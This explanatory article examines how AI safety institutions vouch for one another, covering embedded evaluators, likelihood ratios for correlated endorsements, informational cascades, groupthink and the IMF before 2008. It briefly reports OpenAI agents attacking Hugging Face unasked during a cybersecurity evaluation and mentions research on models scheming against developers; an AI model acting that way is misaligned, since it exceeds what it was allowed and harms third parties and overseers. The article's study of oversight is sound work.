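# Mutual endorsement and weak criticism among AI safety institutions

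## The institutions and the ways they vouch for one another

AI safety institutions are the organisations that build advanced AI models, test them for danger, advise on their use or pay for the testing. A few frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The other institutions are government institutes, outside evaluators, expert panels and charitable funders. Much of what the public knows about the risks of a new model comes from these organisations.

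AI safety institutions are few and depend on one another. Companies give evaluators access to models, then mention the evaluators' work in their safety documents. Evaluators advise governments, funders support evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Many of these dealings are forms of *endorsement*, which here means any act by which one institution lends credibility to another: praise, a favourable review, a joint statement, a partnership, or a citation as proof of safety. In *cross-scrutiny*, which is less comfortable, one institution examines another and may publish criticism.

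When outsiders hear that one institution has endorsed another, they tend to assume that it has also scrutinised it. A company's announcement that independent experts have tested its model is informative only if those experts could have found a fault and published it. As ties between organisations have grown, so has the worry that organisations that keep vouching for each other may become unable to criticise each other. The usual reply is that nobody without ties can see enough to criticise anything important. Both the worry and the reply could be partly right.

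### Who they are and what power they have

The companies hold most of the power because they have the models. Each company decides who may test its models, how deeply and for how long, and most outside testing so far has happened because a company agreed to it.

Government AI institutes are state bodies that test advanced models. The two most important are the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. They are publicly funded and can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, but they too can test a company's models only with its agreement. Regulators such as the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, can compel companies to cooperate.

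Third-party evaluators are outside both the companies and the government. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measines what AI agents can do on their own and reviews companies' risk assessments. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Transluce studies how well companies' own tests capture behaviour such as deception, and SecureBio works on biological risk. These organisations are far smaller than the ones they examine. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) puts METR's staff at about 35 and Anthropic's in the thousands. An evaluator cannot stop a release, but it can publish its findings, or withdraw and explain why. Its power to do either depends on the terms it accepted at the start.

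Two industry bodies set common practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 so that companies could share safety methods, and it does not grade its members. The AI Evaluator Forum does something similar for outside evaluators. It promotes AEF-1, a standard that lists the conditions under which an outside evaluation should count as credible.

Some overseers are part of the companies' own governance. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who own no shares in the company, and Anthropic gave them the right to elect some of its directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a board committee that can delay a model's release. These formal powers are stronger than any evaluator's, but each company created the body that oversees it, and neither body usually publishes its findings. The expert panel behind the International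 AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveys research for governments and does no testing of its own. It has influence because it decides which findings look well established, and for frontier models, many of those findings come from the companies and their evaluators.

Philanthropic funders decide which evaluators exist. Gyges describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its main donors are also investors in Anthropic, which is one of several reasons Gyges distrusts the whole arrangement.

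Finally, some reviewers need very little from the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, grades the companies in a regular index. Commentators such as Gyges work from public documents. These reviewers come closest to being an unconnected comparison group, but they can still have leanings, as the pause letter shows.

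### From Bletchley to the embedded evaluators

Most of these institutions date from 2023 or later. In July of that year, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. In September, some companies began to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and guard against them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces this practice. In November, the British government brought ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Around that summit, Britain launched its institute, the United States announced its own, and the governments commissioned the report that Bengio's panel now writes.

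At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies. Four more joined later, and twelve had published them by the time METR compared the policies. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. Only those two companies took part until 2026, when the US government added Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web, a technology news site, remarked in its report on the expansion that the evaluators and the evaluated come from the same talent pool.

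In all this testing, outsiders received a nearly finished model shortly before launch, spent days or weeks testing it and reported their results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

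Anthropic's chief executive drew the same lesson in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of *embedded evaluators* ongoing, employee-like access to verify safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He named METR as an example, compared the role to that of supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same on September 12. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Elon Musk also replied favourably, then asked whether an industry should police itself at all, and whether the head of the company winning the race should set its pace.

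On September 18 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, and acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The same day, more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed the pledges and listed what would make them credible. On September 29 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026) summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

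The pledges began to take effect in October, when METR's team started to receive employee-like access at Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR published a first assessment on November 5. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's pilot puts six people inside OpenAI for four months, which is long by earlier standards, but their access is limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) soon reported that some safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to. In the same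 month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, included embedded evaluators among five elements for a future law.

In three years, outside testing went from a promise at a summit to evaluators working inside two of the companies. Each step gave evaluators a better view of the company they were testing, but also tied them more closely to it.

### Explicit, institutional and implied endorsement

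Explicit endorsements, such as joint statements, are easy to recognise because people put their names to a judgment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 workers at those companies asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down. In doing so, people at rival firms vouched for one another's concern. Amodei's September essay linked to their campaign and adopted its phrase "pacing the frontier".

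Favourable reviews are also explicit endorsements, and they can include criticism for readers to weigh against the praise. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework, but wrote that the companies' frameworks, including Anthropic's, have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority.

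Institutions endorse one another through working arrangements such as partnerships, consortium memberships and shared standards. METR's homepage lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, membership of a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, a partnership with the UK institute, and technical assistance to the European AI Office. Each arrangement has a practical purpose, but as a by-product METR looks more authoritative and the companies look more responsible. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows the two organisations' logos side by side, so readers see the association before they read the conditions underneath.

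Standards work in a similar way. The September letter cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1, and people from all three signed it in a personal capacity. This overlap doesn't suggest bad intent, since the people best able to write rules for evaluators are mostly evaluators. But it means that whether an evaluator meets the AEF-1 standard depends partly on evaluators' own views of what evaluators should be.

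Implied endorsement occurs when readers infer an approval that nobody has given. This usually happens through the system card, a document that a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. If the card names an outside tester, many readers will assume that the model passed an outside test, but the testing itself varies a lot. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the outside testers included CAISI, the UK institute and Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was between two and three weeks. The two government bodies examined cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and the safeguards. The most generous access included versions without the usual filters. This was real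 testing, but it was brief and covered only certain things. Neither government approved the model, though a reader who saw only the names could easily suppose that both had.

In 2024, many people who worked on AI safety believed that METR had standing relationships with the leading labs and saw their models before release. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked the companies' safety practices, wrote that this was wrong. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. The blog could find only one recent case of any lab sharing a model before release with an outside evaluator of dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had done so with the UK institute, but the sharing was minimal.

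METR made the same correction. One of its staff said it had written publicly to dispel the idea that it had official oversight ties with all the labs and would raise the alarm if something was badly wrong. The staff member explained that METR did not want to "accidentally safety-wash", meaning to make companies look safer than anyone had shown them to be. The same person conceded that METR lacked the capacity to test every lab's models at short notice, but said the larger obstacle was the companies' limited willingness to share access, and that Anthropic, among others, could have been doing substantially more.

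No company had lied, but people had come to see two real tests in 2023 as permanent monitoring of the industry. AI Lab Watch suspected that reports of labs promising the UK institute early access to their models were similarly exaggerated. It guessed that politicians and journalists had inferred a firm promise from a summit session that contained none. The blog also erred in the other direction when its first version left out some external testing of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it added after a reader pointed out the omission. If specialists who follow the subject for a living can be this wrong about who was checking whom, ordinary readers of a system card have little chance of getting it right.

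The episode also counts somewhat in METR's favour. An evaluator gains standing when people overrate its role, and METR gave up some of that standing by correcting them, while also mildly criticising Anthropic in public. But METR risked fairly little, because it had no current access to lose and the correction concerned its own role rather than a fault in a company's model. It is harder to know whether an evaluator working inside the company would be as frank about a serious fault.

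### A question that evidence can settle

To test whether ties to a company weaken criticism, one could have reviewers with and without such ties examine the same thing. The comparison would show whether the connected reviewers find fewer problems, publish fewer of the problems they find, and word what they publish more mildly. Without such a comparison, the answer depends on the temperament of the person asked.

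A connected evaluator may find far more than an outsider but publish less of it, so what an evaluator finds should be considered separately from what it publishes. A count of published faults would miss both effects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) partly fits this pattern. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

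It is hard to test cleanly whether ties to a company make reviewers milder. Reviewers usually gain access and ties together, so those with ties rarely see the same evidence as those without. Companies also choose their evaluators and may choose gentle ones, in which case the selection, not the relationship, would explain the mild reviews. The companies that invite scrutiny may also be safer than the rest, in which case fewer adverse findings about them would be accurate. The useful cases avoid one of these problems, such as when a reviewer with ties and one without judge the same document, or when an evaluator's reports change after its ties do.

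"Connected" also needs a definition, and the parties define it differently. Anthropic requires that its evaluators hold no equity in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally, and it evidently thinks METR meets that standard. The AI Evaluator Forum letter rules out ownership or governance by a frontier company, other significant business with the company under evaluation, and any payment that depends on the findings. Gyges would apply the rules for financial auditors, which also count friendships, past romances and shared housing, and doubts that METR's staff would pass. A study that used the narrowest definition could report that independent evaluators criticise freely, yet leave most of Gyges's concerns untested.

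There are three positions in the debate over ties between these institutions. The first is that ties compromise judgment. Gyges argues that METR cannot check Anthropic because it is socially and financially close to the company and can work there only as long as Anthropic allows. The second is that evaluators need ties to get expertise and access. Apollo Research argues that severe risks can arise inside a company long before release and depend on procedures that outsiders cannot observe. The third is that ties are tolerable under formal rules, such as the AI Evaluator Forum letter's demands for editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest and protection from retaliation.

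Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) borrows from independent auditing in other industries, but warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

The positions lead to different predictions. If Gyges is right, connected reviewers should publish less and write more mildly than others with the same evidence. If access matters most, connected reviewers should find enough additional information to outweigh whatever they withhold or soften. If rules matter most, the gap in publication and tone should shrink where an evaluator controls its own report and cannot lose its funding over the report's contents.

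## How much evidence an endorsement carries

If an evaluator praises the way a company tests its models for danger, the *likelihood ratio* determines how much a reader should update. This ratio is the chance of praise if the testing is sound, divided by the chance of praise if it is not. The reader multiplies their starting odds that the testing is sound by this ratio to get their new odds.

Suppose a friendly evaluator praises sound testing 95% of the time and unsound testing 40% of the time (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of its praise is 0.95 divided by 0.40, or 2.375. After seeing the praise, a reader who started undecided, at odds of one to one, should move to odds of 2.375 to one, or about 70% confidence that the testing is sound. A sceptic who started at 20% should move to 37%.

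An evaluator that praises everything is as likely to praise a bad company as a good one. Its praise therefore has a likelihood ratio of one and gives readers no reason to change their opinion of the company, even if the evaluator is an expert.

The reader also needs to know how the company selected the praise. Suppose it asked five such evaluators, each working alone, and quoted one who was favourable. Even if the testing is unsound, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five would praise it. A single favourable quotation should then raise an undecided reader's confidence that the testing is sound from 50% to only 52%.

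### Five endorsers may be worth one and a half

If five evaluators each reach their own judgment and all praise the testing, the reader multiplies the odds by 2.375 five times, which gives about 76 to one, or 99% confidence. But if one evaluator did the work and the other four repeated its verdict, the reader has only one independent judgment and should stay at 70%.

Most real groups of endorsers are somewhere in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as some smaller number of independent ones. For sources that are all equally correlated, Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the result as:

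effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of endorsers and r is the correlation between their errors. r is zero if knowing one endorser's mistakes doesn't help predict another's, and one if they always go wrong together. With five endorsers and r at 0.6, the effective number is 5 divided by 3.4, or about 1.5. As more endorsers join, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is about 1.7 when r is 0.6.

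The table applies this to a reader who starts undecided and hears only praise from evaluators like the one above. The middle column is approximate because Clemen and Winkler worked with numerical estimates, not verdicts of praise or blame.

| Endorsers | Independent | Correlated, r = 0.6 | All repeating one judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 85% | 75% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 78% | 70% |
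| 20 | over 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

A sixth endorser from the same circle as the first five would raise the effective number of independent endorsers by about 0.03, while an equally skilled outsider whose errors are independent of theirs would raise it by 1. So it can make sense to consult a somewhat weaker reviewer from outside the circle before another strong one from inside it.

Unanimous praise can become less convincing as the number of endorsers grows. Suppose there is a 60% chance that all the endorsers are repeating one verdict and a 40% chance that each judged independently, which also makes the correlation 0.6. Five favourable verdicts out of five then leave the reader 78% confident that the practice is sound, much as before. Twenty out of twenty leave the reader only 75% confident, and fifty out of fifty only 71%. Fifty independent evaluators would almost certainly include someone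 who disliked even a sound practice, so the lack of any dissent suggests copying.

### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The hope that many reviewers are safer than one has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that when a group votes on a question with a right answer, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if each member is more likely right than wrong and the members' errors are independent. If five independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With twenty-five such reviewers, it is right 98% of the time.

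Friendly reviewers can fail Condorcet's first condition without anyone noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the usual modern version of the theorem requires members to be right more often than wrong in each kind of case, not just on average. For example, if sound and unsound testing were equally common, evaluators who praised sound testing 95% of the time and unsound testing 60% of the time would be right about two times in three. Yet a large panel of them would endorse practically every unsound practice by a majority. Because about 5% would object to sound testing and about 40% to unsound testing, published dissent would be more informative to a reader than the majority's verdict.

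The independence condition fails more often. Two reviewers who have never spoken can still make the same mistake if they read the same report or learned the same methods. Ladha studied correlated votes in 1992 and, according to Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2016), showed that Condorcet's conclusion for very large groups still holds if the average correlation between voters is small enough. One source of correlation in Ladha's work is a few dominant schools of thought, whose members tend to vote alike.

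This fits with the ceiling of 1/r, which rises when the average correlation falls. Ten endorsers from a single school with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. If the same ten are split evenly between two unrelated schools, they provide as much as about 2.9. Pivato's results also show that large groups can still find the right answer if their social network is not too densely connected and no member has too much influence over the rest. AI safety institutions are too few and too closely tied for theorems about large, loosely connected crowds to offer much reassurance.

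### What r might be

Nobody has measured r for AI safety institutions. That would require many cases in which several institutions judged the same practice and it later became clear who was right. Very few such cases exist so far, so any estimate of how independent the institutions are is a guess.

Studies of human experts suggest that 0.6 is a plausible guess. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies they cite found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and above 0.8 in economic modelling and sports forecasting. But these are correlations between opinions, and experts also agree when they are all correct, so the figures probably overstate how correlated their errors are.

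Researchers have measured shared error more directly in AI models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same skill would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

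*SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same with 21 AI judges that labelled products for online shops, which together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so even models from unrelated developers shared many errors. The panel still did better than any single judge, whereas Kohli's best judge roughly matched or beat the whole panel in that study.

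*RoPoLL* (2026) compared the scores that thirteen AI judges gave on three datasets. The average correlation was 0.49 on the two datasets that relied on human assessments and 0.71 on the one whose reference labels came from another AI model, GPT-4. The paper's explanation is that judges trained on similar scoring rules converge on similar scores. Human evaluators who adopt a common standard might converge similarly, but language models are a poor stand-in for institutions, which, unlike these judges, can send someone to look at new evidence.

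### When reviewers agree because they share evidence

High correlation between experts can be a sign of competence, since competent chemists who test the same sample will agree. In Broomell and Budescu's model, random error makes experts less correlated, so a panel could look more independent simply because its members do sloppy work. Agreement among AI evaluators may therefore mean that the evidence is clear and they have all read it correctly.

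When endorsers have all read the same evidence, their agreement is only as reliable as that evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, and every juror who sees it reasonably concludes that the person is guilty. Adding jurors helps correct individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but doesn't make the evidence less misleading. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. If the evidence misleads one time in ten, even a large, highly competent jury will be wrong about one time in ten.

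If ten experts endorse an AI company's model after reading its system card, their agreement is good evidence that the card supports the company's conclusion. It is weak evidence that the card is accurate or complete, because all ten depend on the same account. An evaluator who runs new tests, or who reads internal records that the card left out, adds evidence that the ten did not have. Defenders of close access therefore have a strong argument that an embedded evaluator could increase what everyone can learn about the model, even if its ties to the company make it somewhat more lenient. But other people can check the evaluator's interpretation only if it publishes the evidence along with the verdict.

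### How endorsements can spread without new evidence

Reviewers often know who has endorsed a company before them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people in this position can end up in an *informational cascade*, where each person's best choice is to follow those who went before, regardless of their own evidence.

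In their simplest model, people decide one after another. Each has a private piece of evidence that is right with the same probability, say 75%, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them. With reviewers deciding whether to endorse a company's testing, it runs like this:

1. Reviewer A has only its own evidence. It is favourable, so A endorses.
2. Reviewer B infers that A's evidence was favourable. If B's evidence is also favourable, B endorses. If B's is unfavourable, the two pieces cancel out and B in effect tosses a coin.
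3. Reviewer C sees two endorsements. A's evidence was certainly favourable and B's probably was. Even if C's own evidence is unfavourable, C should still be about 58% confident that the testing is sound, so C endorses.
4. Reviewer D realises that C would have endorsed either way and learns nothing from C's decision. D is therefore in the position C was in, and endorses too.

Every later reviewer does the same. A hundred endorsements then contain no more evidence than the first two, and a reader who sees all hundred should be about 81% confident. This happens even when every reviewer is careful and honest. If each reviewer's own evidence is right 75% of the time, the group settles on the wrong answer in 19% of cases, however many reviewers take part. Five reviewers who decided without seeing one another's choices and took a majority vote would be wrong in only 10%.

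Small public disclosures can break a cascade because so little evidence supports it. If someone publishes an unfavourable finding exactly as reliable as one reviewer's private evidence, it offsets most of the evidence in the first two endorsements. The next reviewer with unfavourable evidence then has good reason to decline, and later reviewers can learn from that decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect over 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time. The chance of settling on the right answer is 81% with no public disclosures, 86% with one on average, and 98% with ten. METR's 2024 correction about its own role was a small disclosure of this kind.

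The order in which reviewers speak also matters. If the best-informed reviewer goes first, the others have reason to copy it, and their own evidence never comes out. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least informed to go first, though they doubt this would happen unprompted. In AI, the most prominent evaluators tend to get early access and so publish first, which is the order most likely to start a cascade. A fairly simple remedy is for reviewers to commit to their findings before they see anyone else's.

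They can also publish their evidence as well as a yes or no. When later reviewers can see the earlier evidence, a long enough run of contrary findings will change their minds. The model fits a list of partners' logos much better than a detailed technical report.

Real institutions may also agree because of psychological pressure, or because they expect praise in return. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity enforced by sanctions becomes harder to break as more people join, while a cascade stays fragile. This difference gives a rough test. If one credible disclosure changes what reviewers say, they were probably following one another for lack of evidence. If the praise continues after everyone has seen bad news, something other than a cascade is sustaining it.

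### Criticism from a friendly reviewer

The friendly evaluator from the start of this section criticises sound testing 5% of the time and unsound testing 60% of the time, so its criticism is twelve times as likely if the testing is unsound. Hearing that criticism should lower an undecided reader's confidence that the testing is sound from 50% to about 8%, whereas praise from the same evaluator would have raised it only to 70%. After the criticism, the reader would need three independent endorsements from equally friendly evaluators to return to roughly even odds.

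Praise from a hostile reviewer is stronger evidence. If the reviewer praises sound testing 60% of the time and unsound testing only 5% of the time, its praise should raise an undecided reader's confidence that the testing is sound from 50% to 92%. The Future of Life Institute has called for a pause in AI development, so its praise for Anthropic's safety framework probably deserves more weight than a compliment from one of Anthropic's partners. By the same logic, METR's mild criticism of Anthropic over access is stronger evidence than a similar complaint from a declared sceptic such as Gyges.

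The political scientist Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argued that a rational decision maker may prefer a biased adviser to a neutral one, even when biased advice is no cheaper or easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy and explained that a biased adviser can be useful because an unexpected recommendation from one gives the decision maker a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

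In a hypothetical case, an official is 80% confident that a company's testing is sound and will delay a release only if that confidence falls below 40%. A neutral reviewer that is right 80% of the time, whether or not testing is sound, criticises the company's testing. The official's confidence falls to 50%, so the release goes ahead. Neither praise nor criticism from this reviewer could have changed the decision, so consulting the reviewer was pointless. Criticism from the friendly evaluator would have cut the official's confidence to 25% and delayed the release.

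However, the friendly evaluator also praises 40% of unsound testing, all of which the official would accept. An official who was initially suspicious and needed strong reassurance before allowing a release would do better with a strict reviewer.

A reviewer can also be too friendly to be useful. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less-informed adviser who shares the leader's aims, or both. A moderately biased adviser can be worth keeping for the information, but if the bias grows large enough, the leader does better to replace that adviser. An evaluator's usefulness depends on how often it criticises testing that deserves it. Suppose fear of losing access cuts that rate from 60% to 10%, while the evaluator still criticises sound testing 5% of the time. A reader who began 50% confident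 that the testing was sound would then be 51% confident after praise and still 33% confident after criticism.

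## Groupthink and what restores dissent

In an informational cascade, reviewers follow one another because earlier choices look like evidence. The psychologist Irving Janis described a more social failure, in which members of a close group can want agreement so much that they suppress their doubts and stop looking for alternatives. He called this *groupthink* in a 1971 magazine article and a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982.

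Janis drew the theory from American policy disasters: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He compared them with two decisions he thought groups had made well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Janis later added the Watergate cover-up, which he considered his best example, according to Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*.

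### Janis's model

In the groupthink model, certain conditions make a group too eager to agree, and this eagerness shows in recognisable symptoms. The group then goes about its decision badly, which makes a bad outcome more likely.

Janis thought the most important condition for groupthink was cohesion, meaning the members' attachment to the group and to each other. He added four faults of organisation: isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a preferred answer, no methodical procedure for weighing options, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress from an outside threat makes groupthink more likely, and so does low self-esteem, for instance after a recent failure.

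Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They censor themselves, mistake silence for unanimity and pressure anyone who objects. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

A group in this state considers few alternatives and doesn't think hard about its objectives. It searches poorly for information and favours information that supports its first choice. Ramon Aldag, a critic of the theory, explains in The Psychologist that members ignore the risks of their chosen option and the benefits of those they rejected, and that they make no contingency plans because they are confident they won't need any.

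In Janis's model, a bad outcome does not by itself show groupthink, because a group can decide carefully and still be unlucky. Someone also has to find the symptoms of groupthink and defects in how the group decided. People often use the term more loosely, for any bad group decision.

### Which parts have held up

The most rigorous historical test, by Tetlock and colleagues in 1992, covered ten decisions. For each one, the researchers sorted a set of statements about group behaviour by how well they fitted historians' accounts, then compared the resulting profile with profiles of ideal groupthink and ideal careful deliberation. The results matched Janis's classifications for all seven of his own cases. Of the other three, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany resembled groupthink, but the American missions to rescue the ship *Mayaguez* and the hostages in Iran did not.

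Historians know how a decision turned out, so they may describe the people behind a disaster as more closed-minded than they were. But the Iran mission failed badly and its profile still didn't match groupthink, which suggests that the method was detecting more than failure.

The laboratory evidence is more limited. Esser found eleven experiments, in which small groups worked on invented problems, such as deciding which employees to lay off first or which items saved from a fire at sea would be most useful for survival. In several, each member knew a fact that nobody else did, so the researchers could see who withheld information. The table summarizes Esser's review of both kinds of evidence.

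| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak or no link | Weak or no support |
| Isolation from outsiders | Among the best predictors | One study, mixed results |
| Leader who pushes an answer | Among the best predictors | Four studies in support, one mixed |
| No methodical procedure | Strong link, in combination with other faults of organisation | Three studies in support, one with no effect |
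| Similar members | Among the best predictors | No study |
| Stress or low self-esteem | Weak or no link | A few signs that threat makes decisions worse |

Among the proposed causes of groupthink, leadership has the most consistent support. In experiments, groups whose leader stated a preferred answer early discussed fewer options and tended to accept that answer. In one of these experiments, by Leana, members went along with the leader's solution but expressed less private agreement with it.

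Good procedure seems to protect even groups that look vulnerable to groupthink. The jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking met five of Janis's seven conditions for groupthink, yet Neck and Moorhead found none of the symptoms, which they credited mostly to the jury's methodical approach. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough, which is a reason for caution about joint statements that every signatory has to accept.

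Of the conditions Janis proposed for groupthink, cohesion, which he put first, has the weakest support. This may be partly because researchers tried to create cohesion in experiments by telling strangers that their personalities were compatible, which is very different from the loyalty of a president's inner circle. The historical evidence has a different weakness. McCauley pointed out that all eight decisions he re-examined involved cohesive groups, though only six showed groupthink. So cohesion doesn't predict which groups will fail, but it could still be necessary for groupthink, because the sample included no loosely knit groups.

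The type of cohesion may also matter. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine laboratory studies and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They did find signs that cohesion harmed decisions in larger groups when it came from personal liking rather than commitment to the task or pride in the group. If this carries over to AI safety, friendships between evaluators and company staff are a bigger worry than a shared belief that the work is important.

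McCauley also distinguished hiding doubts from sincerely agreeing, which Janis had conflated. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, some advisers had private doubts but agreed in public. In the other four groupthink cases, members sincerely came to believe what the group believed. Protecting dissenters would help silent doubters speak up, but does little for a group in which nobody has doubts.

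Critics have questioned whether the theory should be kept at all. Aldag and Fuller argued in 1993 that a study should count as support only if all the conditions, symptoms and defects appear, which almost never happens. They proposed a more general model of how groups solve problems. Esser prefers to treat groupthink as a syndrome that people can recognise from most of its signs, which lets more cases count as support but makes the theory harder to refute. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the groupthink model and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few.

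In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron revised the theory, arguing that the symptoms of groupthink are common in ordinary groups and don't depend on a crisis or a tight inner circle. In his version, it is enough that people identify with a group, can tell what its members think, and doubt their own ability to judge the question.

### The IMF before the financial crisis

Janis wrote about small groups with one leader and one decision to make. AI safety institutions have no common leader and seldom meet to decide anything together. Much of his model, such as the pressure on dissenters in meetings, therefore doesn't apply to them directly. But organisations can still hire similar people and stop listening to outsiders. Baron's conditions apply even more easily, because a person can identify with a whole field and feel unqualified to contradict its leading experts.

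The International Monetary Fund (IMF) shows how this can happen to an organisation whose job is to judge others. Its staff monitor the economies of member countries and are supposed to warn of danger. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examined how well they did this from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators read internal and published documents, surveyed staff, and interviewed people inside the IMF and in national governments. They asked whether the IMF had noticed the growing risks and told its members about them, and didn't fault it for failing to predict the crisis.

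The IMF mostly did not warn of the 2008 financial crisis, and it praised the countries where the crisis began. In 2005 IMF staff described the American financial sector as "resilient and well regulated", and a 2006 review of Britain was similarly positive. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the IMF praised the United States for its light-touch regulation and recommended the American and British approaches to other advanced countries. IMF staff told Germany and Canada that their banks were less profitable than foreign ones. The IMF wanted such countries to remove "impediments", some of which later helped to protect them.

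The institutions that gave these endorsements did little to scrutinize one another. The IMF relied largely on the national authorities' own assessments of their banks. Between 2004 and 2007, it repeatedly asked to carry out a full review of the American financial system, and the American authorities refused each time. An internal task force still held up the IMF's 2006 report on the United States as an example of best practice.

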